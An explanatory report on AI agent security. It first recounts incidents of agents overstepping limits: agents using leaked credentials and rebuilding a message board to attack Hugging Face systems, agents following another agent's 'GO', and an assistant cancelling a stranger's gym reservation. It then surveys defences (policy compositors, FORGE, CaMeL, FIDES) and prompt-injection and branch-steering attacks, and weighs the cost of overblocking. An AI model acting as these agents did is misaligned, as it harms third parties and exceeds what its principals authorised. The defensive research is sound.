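
After the July 5 alert, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Three days later, agents had rebuilt the message board using requests that did not require a login, so better credentials alone were evidently not enough. An offline package service preloaded with approved packages would have blocked this route to the internet, though it would have been less convenient. OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it was not running that monitoring on these tests.

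The agents kept going partly because many of their tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

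Some agents recognised that they were going too far. In its reasoning, one described using a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized". A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Indirect prompt injection exploits much the same weakness, but here no person had written the instructions.

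### A place on a gym waiting list

ABC News in Australia reported a much smaller case in August 2026. A man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the permitted limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a full class, and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. In messages quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the assistant replied that the system did not check who could cancel a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, "and it actually went through", which moved Andrew up to third.

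In this case, an assistant with no special access was connected to one outside service, a booking system. The system accepted a single request that it should have refused because the reservation belonged to a stranger. The stranger lost their place, and the assistant could not restore it. The booking system would have prevented this by checking who owned the reservation.

On the user's side, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that might affect other people. This review could have worked here if the assistant had described the step accurately. Andrew had asked whether a move was possible, and the assistant treated the question as permission to try.

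### How often was chaining decisive?

Chaining was decisive in three of the six cases, meaning that the harm required several linked steps. Every step would have looked acceptable to a reviewer who saw it alone in only two of those three cases, both demonstrations.

| Case | Kind | Source of the access | Was chaining decisive? | Did each step look acceptable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | The employee's own rights | Yes | Yes |
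| GitHub MCP | Demonstration | One token for public and private repositories | Yes | Yes |
| Salesloft Drift | Criminal attack | Stolen tokens | No, the agent was not involved | No |
| AISI test | No attacker | An open internet connection | No, though it made the attack more persuasive | No |
| Hugging Face | No attacker | A shared credential, then exposed and stolen ones | Yes | No |
| Gym booking | No attacker | The user's access to a faulty booking system | No | No |

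The AISI case is debatable. The agent took many connected steps, and the fake accounts made sense only as support for the malicious code. But submitting that code to a stranger's project was already an attack, and a control that blocked this one action would have been enough.

The confirmed losses in these cases came from stolen credentials and clearly unauthorized actions. Ordinary security measures could have prevented them, such as restricting where a token works, blocking a route to the internet or checking who owns a booking. A company with a limited budget should probably start with these measures. Only EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration are pure examples of composition risk.

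Composition risk may already have caused breaches that companies didn't notice, so we can't conclude that it is mostly theoretical. If the support agent leaked one customer's data to another, the only trace would be normal-looking log entries. Other failures are easier to detect. A malicious pull request is easy to recognise once somebody looks at it, and the owner of a missing reservation may complain.

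### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of times a failure could have happened. Nobody publishes the number of opportunities for failure for agents in ordinary use. The count of failures is incomplete because companies must notice a failure and then choose, or be required, to disclose it.

In UK AISI's test, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs (8%), and Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 (21%). These rates come from one difficult challenge with safeguards off and, in some runs, faulty instructions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. UK AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

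Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth case, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

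Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them probably had no outside system to attack. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet after telling them they were in a simulation. The number of incidents depended more on that mistake than on how many transcripts Anthropic searched.

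## How can one policy cover a whole chain of tools?

In EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration, the agents made only calls that their permissions allowed. To stop leaks like these, a company needs rules about which calls may occur together. In July 2026, Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft proposed deriving such rules from the policies of individual tools. Their Dynamic Security Control Compositor merges those policies into one policy for the whole session. It blocks a session from starting if the tools conflict, and can end a session later because of the data the agent has read.

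### What a tool's policy contains

Every tool needs a policy with the same six parts. The examples below come from the researchers' own catalogue.

| Part | Meaning | Database query | Email sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control bindings | The NIST controls that apply, each set to ALLOW, RESTRICT or DENY | Access enforcement and least privilege at RESTRICT | Boundary protection at DENY, protection of data in transit at RESTRICT |
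| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | Confidential | Internal |
| Transmission prohibition | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation | No | No |
| Flow direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally | Internal only | Outbound |
| Permitted zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run (any, if unset) | None listed | None listed |
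| Maximum session lifetime | How long a session with this tool may last | 24 hours | 48 hours |

ALLOW permits an operation, RESTRICT permits it with auditing, and DENY blocks it. These settings are separate from the four sensitivity levels, one of which is called Restricted.

### How the policies combine

When an agent requests a set of tools, the compositor takes the strictest value of each part:

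- restriction level, for each control: *L* = max(*l*₁, …, *l*ₙ)
- sensitivity: *C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ), where *C*₀ is the sensitivity of the data the session starts with
- transmission prohibition: *φ* = max(*φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ), where 1 means prohibited and 0 means not
- network zones: *Z* = *Z*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Z*ₙ, the zones that every tool permits
- session lifetime: *τ* = min(*τ*₁, …, *τ*ₙ)

For example, the catalogue's database tool and code interpreter are both Confidential and internal-only. The database tool has a lifetime of 24 hours and the code interpreter has a lifetime of 12, so a session that uses both is Confidential and can last up to 12 hours.

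Flow direction has no formula, but the compositor checks whether any tool is outbound. It rejects an outbound tool if the session has a transmission prohibition or a sensitivity of Confidential or higher. It also rejects an outbound tool in any session above Public if a control on data leaving the organisation is set to DENY. A session also fails if it has no permitted zone left. Each rejection names the policy that caused it.

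The compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must also have a classification at least as high as the session's sensitivity. Taint mode drops this requirement, so a tool with a lower classification can process sensitive data as long as the output keeps the higher label. (Taint is a label recording that data or a session has touched sensitive or untrusted material. The compositor tracks only sensitivity.)

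Adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but can't loosen it, because one more value can't lower a maximum or raise a minimum, and one more set can't enlarge an intersection. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer who adds a tool to an approved chain only needs to assess what that tool contributes.

The compositor still has to examine the full set of tools, because three tools can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose their permitted zones are:

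- *Z*₁ = {A, B}
- *Z*₂ = {B, C}
- *Z*₃ = {A, C}

Tools 1 and 2 can both run in zone B, tools 2 and 3 in zone C, and tools 1 and 3 in zone A. But there is no zone that all three can run in, so the compositor rejects the set. Only zones can make a set fail when every pair in it is compatible, so for the other parts, checking every pair is enough.

### Tracking the data at run time

Nobody knows at the start of a session which records the agent will open. A file reader with a Confidential classification might open only public documents, or it might open a Restricted one that its policy doesn't cover. The compositor therefore looks up the label of each resource as the agent opens it, and updates the session's taint:

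*C*ₛ ← max(*C*ₛ, *C*ᵣ) and *φ*ₛ ← max(*φ*ₛ, *φ*ᵣ)

Here *s* stands for the session and *r* for the resource. Neither value can fall until the session ends.

Before each call, the compositor checks for a transmission prohibition, which can come from the tools' policies or from data the agent has read. If there is one and the agent calls an outbound tool, the compositor revokes the session, which blocks all further calls. It also revokes the session if the agent tries to open prohibited data while the session includes an outbound tool.

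In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries, which are Confidential and carry a prohibition. The query succeeds, but when the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. It would block even a file that contained only product prices, because taint is tracked for the session rather than for each file.

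These runtime checks all depend on the transmission prohibition. A record labelled Confidential without the prohibition would not trigger them, so the support agent's company would need to set both labels on its customer records.

### The support agent's ordinary job

Suppose a malicious email causes the support agent to look up a customer and send the details to a website. The compositor would reject a session containing both the lookup tool and the web tool before the agent read the email. It would also reject the combination the agent needs to do its ordinary work of looking up customers and emailing replies.

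| Tools in the session | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential database lookup and Public web request | Rejected, because the web tool lacks clearance for Confidential data | Rejected, because an outbound tool may not join a Confidential session |
| Confidential database lookup and Internal email | Rejected, because the email tool lacks clearance for Confidential data | Rejected, because an outbound tool may not join a Confidential session |
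| Internal wiki reader and Internal email | Rejected, because the email policy sets boundary protection to DENY | Rejected for the same reason |

The reply fails even if it contains only the customer's own data, because the rules don't depend on who receives it. Raising the email tool's classification to Confidential would satisfy the clearance check, but the ban on outbound tools in Confidential sessions would still apply. If the company lowered the customer records' classification to Internal, the email policy's DENY would block the reply. Even a Public label would not help, because the email policy conflicts with every other policy in the catalogue.

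Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing long workflows into shorter chains, each with its own approval. The support agent could look up the record in one session and send the reply in another. But the second session would start with Confidential data, so an accurate *C*₀ would block the email again. *C*₀ is optional and defaults to Public, so if the company leaves it out, the email goes through, but only because the data has lost its label.

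### A narrow release rule

The support agent needs declassification, a controlled exception that permits a specified release of sensitive data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that, without such exceptions, conservative restrictions can prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks.

Redesigning the system is only a partial substitute. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep, the gradual spread of sensitive labels through a system as agents share data. Their simulations used abstract tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls and no language model. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents can also create many more connections to monitor, and even an ideal layout did not stop the labels from spreading.

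For the support agent, a release rule might let the email tool send the subscription plan, product version and invoice numbers from one customer's record to the verified address on that record, once per ticket. Ordinary code can check the record, the recipient and the number of emails. Governance staff would approve the list of fields, and engineers would test that the rule releases nothing else.

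The text of the reply is harder to check because the model writes it. The company could have code insert the approved fields into a fixed template. It could also give the agent a token limited to that customer's record and start each ticket with an empty context, so that the agent has no other customer's data to leak.

*Agent libOS* (2026) ties a one-time release to a particular agent, destination and message. This is precise, but it would be too slow for hundreds of routine replies if a person had to approve each release.

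*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share data. When the check requires judging what a text reveals, a separate language model compares the text with the protected records, without seeing the agent's conversation. In the researchers' tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative defence tested. The researchers did not design the system to stop prompt injection, so the support agent would need other protection against malicious emails.

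### What the evaluation measured

Schneider and colleagues tested the composition rules on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. They counted how many of the possible combinations the compositor would block.

| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
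| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These rates depend on the catalogue. Clearance mode blocks any combination of policies with different classifications, and the researchers spread their 16 policies over all four levels. If every policy had been Confidential and internal-only, with compatible zones, the compositor would have blocked nothing. In taint mode, all 51 blocked pairs include an outbound policy, and 15 of them include the email policy. Every blocked triple contains a blocked pair, so the catalogue has no case like the three-zone example.

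The evaluation did not measure how many attacks the compositor stops or how many tasks an agent can still complete. It also gave each combination equal weight, although a company might use one pair of tools every day and never use another.

The researchers demonstrated runtime tracking on three scenarios, including the one with the salary data. Under the published composition rules, none of these sessions should have started, because each combines a Confidential file or database tool with an outbound tool. The salary query should also have ended its session immediately, since the agent had a cloud upload tool. The scenarios show how taint accumulates, but they don't test the two stages together.

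The compositor also allows some dangerous combinations. An agent can write a script with the catalogue's file writer and run it with the code interpreter, even in clearance mode, because both are Confidential and internal-only. Taint mode also lets the file writer combine with the shell, which runs commands on the machine. Either combination could allow the attack in which an agent saves a forbidden command to a file and then runs the file. Nothing leaves the organisation, so rules about sensitivity have no reason to block it. (Labels for untrusted content, covered in the next section, can catch some of these cases.)

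This weakens the claim that a reviewer needs to consider only the new tool. Adding the shell to a session with the file writer raises the sensitivity to Restricted, prohibits transmission and cuts the lifetime from 24 hours to four. The policy is stricter in every respect, but the agent can now run any script it writes.

### Is overblocking the safer mistake?

Schneider and colleagues accept that their rules will block some legitimate work. They argue that this mistake, unlike a disclosure, can be undone, because the people affected will notice it and the log shows which policy to amend. They also expect such blocks to be rare, since tools at the same level can almost always be combined.

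The argument about disclosure is sound for a single decision, but the expectation of only minor drawbacks doesn't fit an agent like this one, whose ordinary job involves both using a Confidential database and sending email.

Staff may also find ways around strict controls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned off all permission prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative that commercial agents offer is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

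These studies concern prompts that a user can dismiss, whereas an employee can't click past a session that the compositor has rejected. But the employee can paste customer records into a personal AI account, and a developer can give a tool a lower classification so that it runs. Either workaround would replace a visible block with a leak that the company's logs might not show. A company can therefore recover from overblocking only if bad policies are fixed before people get used to working around them. It could watch for overblocking by tracking how long blocked jobs wait and how many exceptions staff request.

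Who can fix a policy depends on who wrote it. Schneider and colleagues propose that a central security team define the sensitivity levels, the set of controls and the minimum classifications, while each tool's developers write its policy. Developers know best what their tool does, but they have an incentive to choose the most permissive policy that lets the tool run, so the central team would also audit those policies.

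This division can leave a team unable to change a policy that blocks its work. If the email policy blocks the support agent, for example, only the policy's owner can relax it, even though the support team has the strongest reason to want it changed. The proposal also works less well for a public MCP server, because its outside developer may know nothing about the company's sensitivity levels. The company would probably have to write that server's policy itself.

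### Writing the rules directly

The compositor applies the same fixed rules to every company. Other systems let each company write its own rules in a declarative language. The company states which conditions allow or block a call, and an engine checks whether they hold.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming that derives conclusions from facts and rules. It gathers facts about each tool from the tool's description, system calls, trial runs and source code. Its engine uses these facts to decide whether to admit the tool, and then to check each call against the current task and earlier calls.

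One ToolGuardian example closely matches the support agent. An agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits each call, but ToolGuardian denies the sequence because sensitive data could reach an outside service. A company can write an exception for a particular workflow, but in the published rules the exception covers a whole type of data flow. Permission to put a product version in a GitHub issue could therefore also let the agent put a payment history there. To prevent that, the company would need to add a rule about which fields the agent can share.

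ToolGuardian, a version in ordinary code, and a language model with full instructions each correctly decided all 20 test scenarios, which the researchers had designed alongside the rules. Without the rules about combinations, the ordinary-code version still got all 12 single-call scenarios right but only four of the eight multi-step ones. Those rules evidently mattered more than the language they were written in.

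Deciding which tools to admit was harder. The researchers tested ToolGuardian on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. Without source code, it rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, but it restricted all eight harmless tools. With source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, which uses Datalog, a query language based on logical rules. FORGE records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each call, and a rule can refer to that history. For example, a rule can block an email to an outsider if both a secret file and an untrusted document may have influenced the email.

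*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets a company list permissions that an agent may not hold together, then check the whole policy before deployment. The paper's customer-service policy had eight permissions and prohibited six of the 28 possible pairs. The check found no way for the agent to combine sensitive data with external communication. It also found that the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer, because two rules conflicted. A check like this could reveal before deployment that a policy blocks the support agent's replies.

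*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Google, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require it to read the transaction history first, then pay only a sender and amount that appear there.

The researchers tested these three systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases. The table compares each system with an agent that lacks it.

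| System and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE with label-based rules, GPT-4o | 14.1% | 0.6% | Down 50.5 points |
| FORGE with rules for each action, GPT-4o | 14.1% | 0.9% | Down 21.2 points |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| Sapien, four newer models | 100% (assumed) | 5–7% | 1–5 fewer of 97 tasks |

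The two FORGE rows are the best evidence here on overblocking, because the same system enforced both sets of rules. The label-based rules block important actions once untrusted content enters the agent's context, and stop confidential data from going to unauthorised recipients. The other rules check whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. They stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks (62.5% against 33.2%).

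The other rows are harder to compare. Both FORGE tests included an extra defence that repeats the user's request, which by itself lowered attack success. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then worked out which attacks the policy still allowed. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, Sapien blocked 65% of attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools blocked 32%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file the agent was supposed to write.

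Sapien is a poor fit for the support agent because the model that writes the policy must receive only trusted instructions, and the agent's tasks arrive in emails from strangers. The company would do better to write standing rules for each type of ticket. Speed is another reason to do so. Sapien increased the average time on the longer tasks from 548 to 679 seconds, mostly because writing each policy took time. FORGE typically checks a call against existing rules in under a millisecond.

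Enforcement can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. In simulated customer service, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. It blocked actions that broke the business's rules and told the agent why, so the agent could correct itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks just before an action can improve results by stopping changes that would make a task impossible to finish. The compositor, by contrast, ends the session after a runtime violation, so the support agent could file an issue and then be stopped before it sends a reply.

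All of these systems depend on accurate facts. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the record of an agent's actions matters as much as the language of the rules. For the support agent, a rule against sending one customer's data to another can work only if the record shows whose data each lookup returned.

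## How can untrusted content be kept from directing the agent?

FORGE, AGENTCAP and the compositor all check a tool call after the model has proposed it. A company can also build the agent so that a malicious email cannot lead the model to propose a call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) bases its designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Untrusted text may supply a value, such as the version number in a bug report, but it may not determine which tool runs next.

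These designs assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. The protection comes from ordinary code around the model, so it doesn't depend on training or filters.

### Choosing the actions before reading the data

The action selector is the simplest of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. An attacker can at most trigger an action on the list. The drawback is that developers have to think of every useful action in advance.

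In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads anything else. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, which came from the user, but it can still rewrite the body of the email.

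In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable's name to a tool without seeing its contents, and ordinary software inserts the value when the call runs.

The other patterns use similar ideas. In map-reduce, a separate model examines each document and returns something as limited as yes or no, so a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect the other files. In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer. In code-then-execute, the model writes its plan as a program.

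### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the code pattern with labels on every value. Like Sapien, it starts from a trusted request, so for the support agent the company would have to supply a standing instruction for each type of ticket. For a fault report, the resulting program might look like this:

```
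email   = read_new_message()
account = look_up(email.sender)
fault   = quarantined_model("Describe the fault", email.body)
issue   = create_issue(fault, account.version)
send_email(email.sender, issue.number)
```

Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on CaMeL, the process has five steps:

1. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the email.
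2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the email, such as a description of the fault, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it).
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

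Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to look up another customer and send that customer's payment history to an outside address. The quarantined model may well follow this instruction, but it can only write text, which the program stores in the variable `fault`. The program still looks up only the sender.

The tags matter when the program takes something more sensitive from the email. If a customer asks for a copy to be sent to their accountant, the program might have the quarantined model extract the accountant's address. An attacker could substitute their own address without changing any step of the plan. The dual LLM pattern alone would not prevent this. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the body of an email, and the policy can block account data from being sent there.

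### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual agent loop but controls what the model sees. It gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data.

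When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. FIDES can then apply two rules before a call:

- Integrity: a consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all its inputs are trusted.
- Confidentiality: data may enter a channel only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of people who will receive it and *S* is the set of people allowed to read it.

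A company can relax the integrity rule for particular inputs. For an outgoing message, it might require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body, since replies to customers usually contain some.

The confidentiality rule also handles the ordinary reply that the compositor blocked. If the permitted readers of Customer A's record are {A, support staff}, the agent may email the record to A. If the agent mixes in Customer B's record, the permitted readers become {A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff}, and the agent can't send the result to either customer.

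The integrity rule would soon halt an ordinary agent, because once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore moves untrusted text into a variable before the planning model sees it, and leaves trusted data visible. The planning model can ask a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer, for example to "fault", "invoice" or "other".

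Costa and colleagues include the form of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy may therefore let it influence a consequential action, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong. The policy would not allow this for a free-text answer from the same email.

### One malicious email under each design

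The table assumes the email described above, which contains a realistic fault report and a hidden instruction to steal another customer's payment history. It also assumes the company has written sensible policies for CaMeL and FIDES.

| Design | What it blocks | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Any action not on the list | Make the agent pick the wrong action from the list |
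| Plan first, execute later | The extra lookup and the extra email | Change any value the model fills in after reading the email |
| Privileged and quarantined models | The same extra calls, and any direct influence on the planner | Put false or malicious text into a variable |
| CaMeL | Also calls that use a value from the wrong source or send data to the wrong person | Falsify the fault report, or steer the program into another of its branches |
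| FIDES | Consequential calls based on untrusted text, and disclosure to anyone not on the record's list of readers | Falsify the fault report, or the answer to a question the planner may ask |

Under every design, the attacker can get a false value into an approved plan. For example, an email might claim that the latest release deletes customers' files. The agent would file a convincing issue, and engineers might spend a night looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The issue could also contain instructions meant for a coding agent that reads the repository later.

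A quarantined model can also leak any data it holds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a model compromised by prompt injection could hide sensitive data in a draft reply using invisible characters. The support agent's quarantined model should therefore read the email without access to the customer's record, and code should add the account details afterwards.

### What a proof can promise

A leak is hard to define when an agent is supposed to disclose some data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. By its definition, an injection causes a leak only if it reveals something that no input could make the reference agent reveal. For example, an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting would send it to an attacker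 who requested one, so an injection that makes the assistant send the calendar doesn't cause a leak. It would cause one if it also made the assistant include a password reset code.

Dongol proved, with a computer checking the proofs, that any fixed plan is secure in this sense if the agent permanently loses every tool an injection could call as soon as it first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. It does not cover poisoned tool descriptions or attacks that do harm without leaking data.

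It is easy to apply the block too late. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool, an injected call can run before the block takes effect. Blocking the tool earlier prevents this, but it also stops the support agent from doing its job, which begins with a stranger's email and ends with a reply. Dongol points out that an agent that isn't allowed to do anything is also secure by this definition, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can do its work.

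### AgentDojo's tasks and scores

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FORGE, AGENTCAP and Sapien, is also the usual test for these designs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 in a later version.

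After each run, AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check what happened in the simulated accounts. It reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its attack success rate was close to zero. Much of the interest in these designs comes from this combination of a strong security guarantee and a small loss in task completion.

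The results for FIDES show a larger cost. The percentages below average the four settings equally, and all four agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 72% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | 39% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 61% | 52% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 50% | 0 |

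The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. The gain was larger with o1, a reasoning model that was better at handling variables. With o1, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks.

The zeros for the full version of FIDES exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's own code counted as successful. Costa and colleagues read these attacks and discounted them for reasons including that the policy had permitted the action or that the attack had changed only the wording of some text. The second reason excludes from the count the false values that these designs are known to let through.

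The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has no such list of attacks and would have to decide for itself which fields a stranger can write to. GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, so these scores are mainly useful for comparing designs.

### Who supplies the labels?

CaMeL and FIDES can only enforce rules about data that carries accurate labels. MCP is little help because its labels are optional hints. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server label each tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", and the system would then ask the user.

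To decide what the labels should prevent, they adapt a safety method from aviation. Developers list the people an agent affects, what each of them could lose, and which actions could cause the loss. For the calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment, this yields a requirement to keep private details out of emails and another to tell every attendee about a change. Each requirement then becomes a rule of one of four kinds:

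- block a flow, such as private data entering an email to a colleague
- require a step, such as one email to each attendee after a change
- allow a step without asking, such as the first of those emails
- ask the user, for example before including a private detail

The rule that requires a step is unusual because most of the systems described so far can only block an agent's actions. An agent can also fail by omitting a step, for example by moving a meeting without telling anyone.

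Doshi and colleagues checked the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. The analysis quickly found a sequence of calls that leaked private data when the rules were absent. With the rules in place, it covered every sequence up to a set length and found no leaks, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. They checked only the design and had not yet built the software to enforce it. They accept that an agent with such guarantees will be less autonomous and less useful, and they recommend agents with narrow jobs, for which developers can state precise requirements.

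When labels come from outside suppliers, a malicious server can provide false ones. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or having somebody certify the labels. Tool descriptions need the same care. Costa and colleagues assume that the descriptions are trustworthy, but *PACE* (2026) is designed for deployments in which the planner also reads descriptions written by attackers. In such a deployment, quarantining every email would not keep the attacker's text away from the planner.

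### Steering a plan through its branches

Real tasks need plans with branches, such as "if the customer reports a fault, file an issue". In 2026, researchers showed that these branches let attackers influence a plan they cannot rewrite.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

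Many of these plans include closing a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen identified it as a cookie notice, so the program took the branch for closing it, and the click led to the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering. They tried two defences, checking the page's code and asking a second model, and found attacks that got past both.

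They left out CaMeL's data policies because a click on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. The support agent doesn't have this problem, since "create an issue" always means the same thing. But if its program pages an engineer whenever a customer reports a security emergency, anyone can trigger the page by claiming an emergency in an email.

CaMeL's interpreter also had gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, discusses two criticisms from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these defences. The first is that the interpreter can miss an influence that passes through a branch. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. The second is that CaMeL leaks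 information when it retries a failed plan. The extended version still misses influences that pass through branches, and it still permits branch steering.

### Is the lost flexibility a passing cost?

Some researchers expect better engineering to remove most of the drawbacks of keeping untrusted content from directing the agent. Others think an agent often must read untrusted text before it can choose its next step, in which case engineering could not help.

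Foerster and colleagues provide good evidence for the optimistic view. With a general prompt, their planner solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. After they taught it to observe the screen and check its assumptions before acting, it solved 35. They conclude that many tasks that seem to require constant feedback are predictable enough to plan in advance, and they expect planning to improve as models do.

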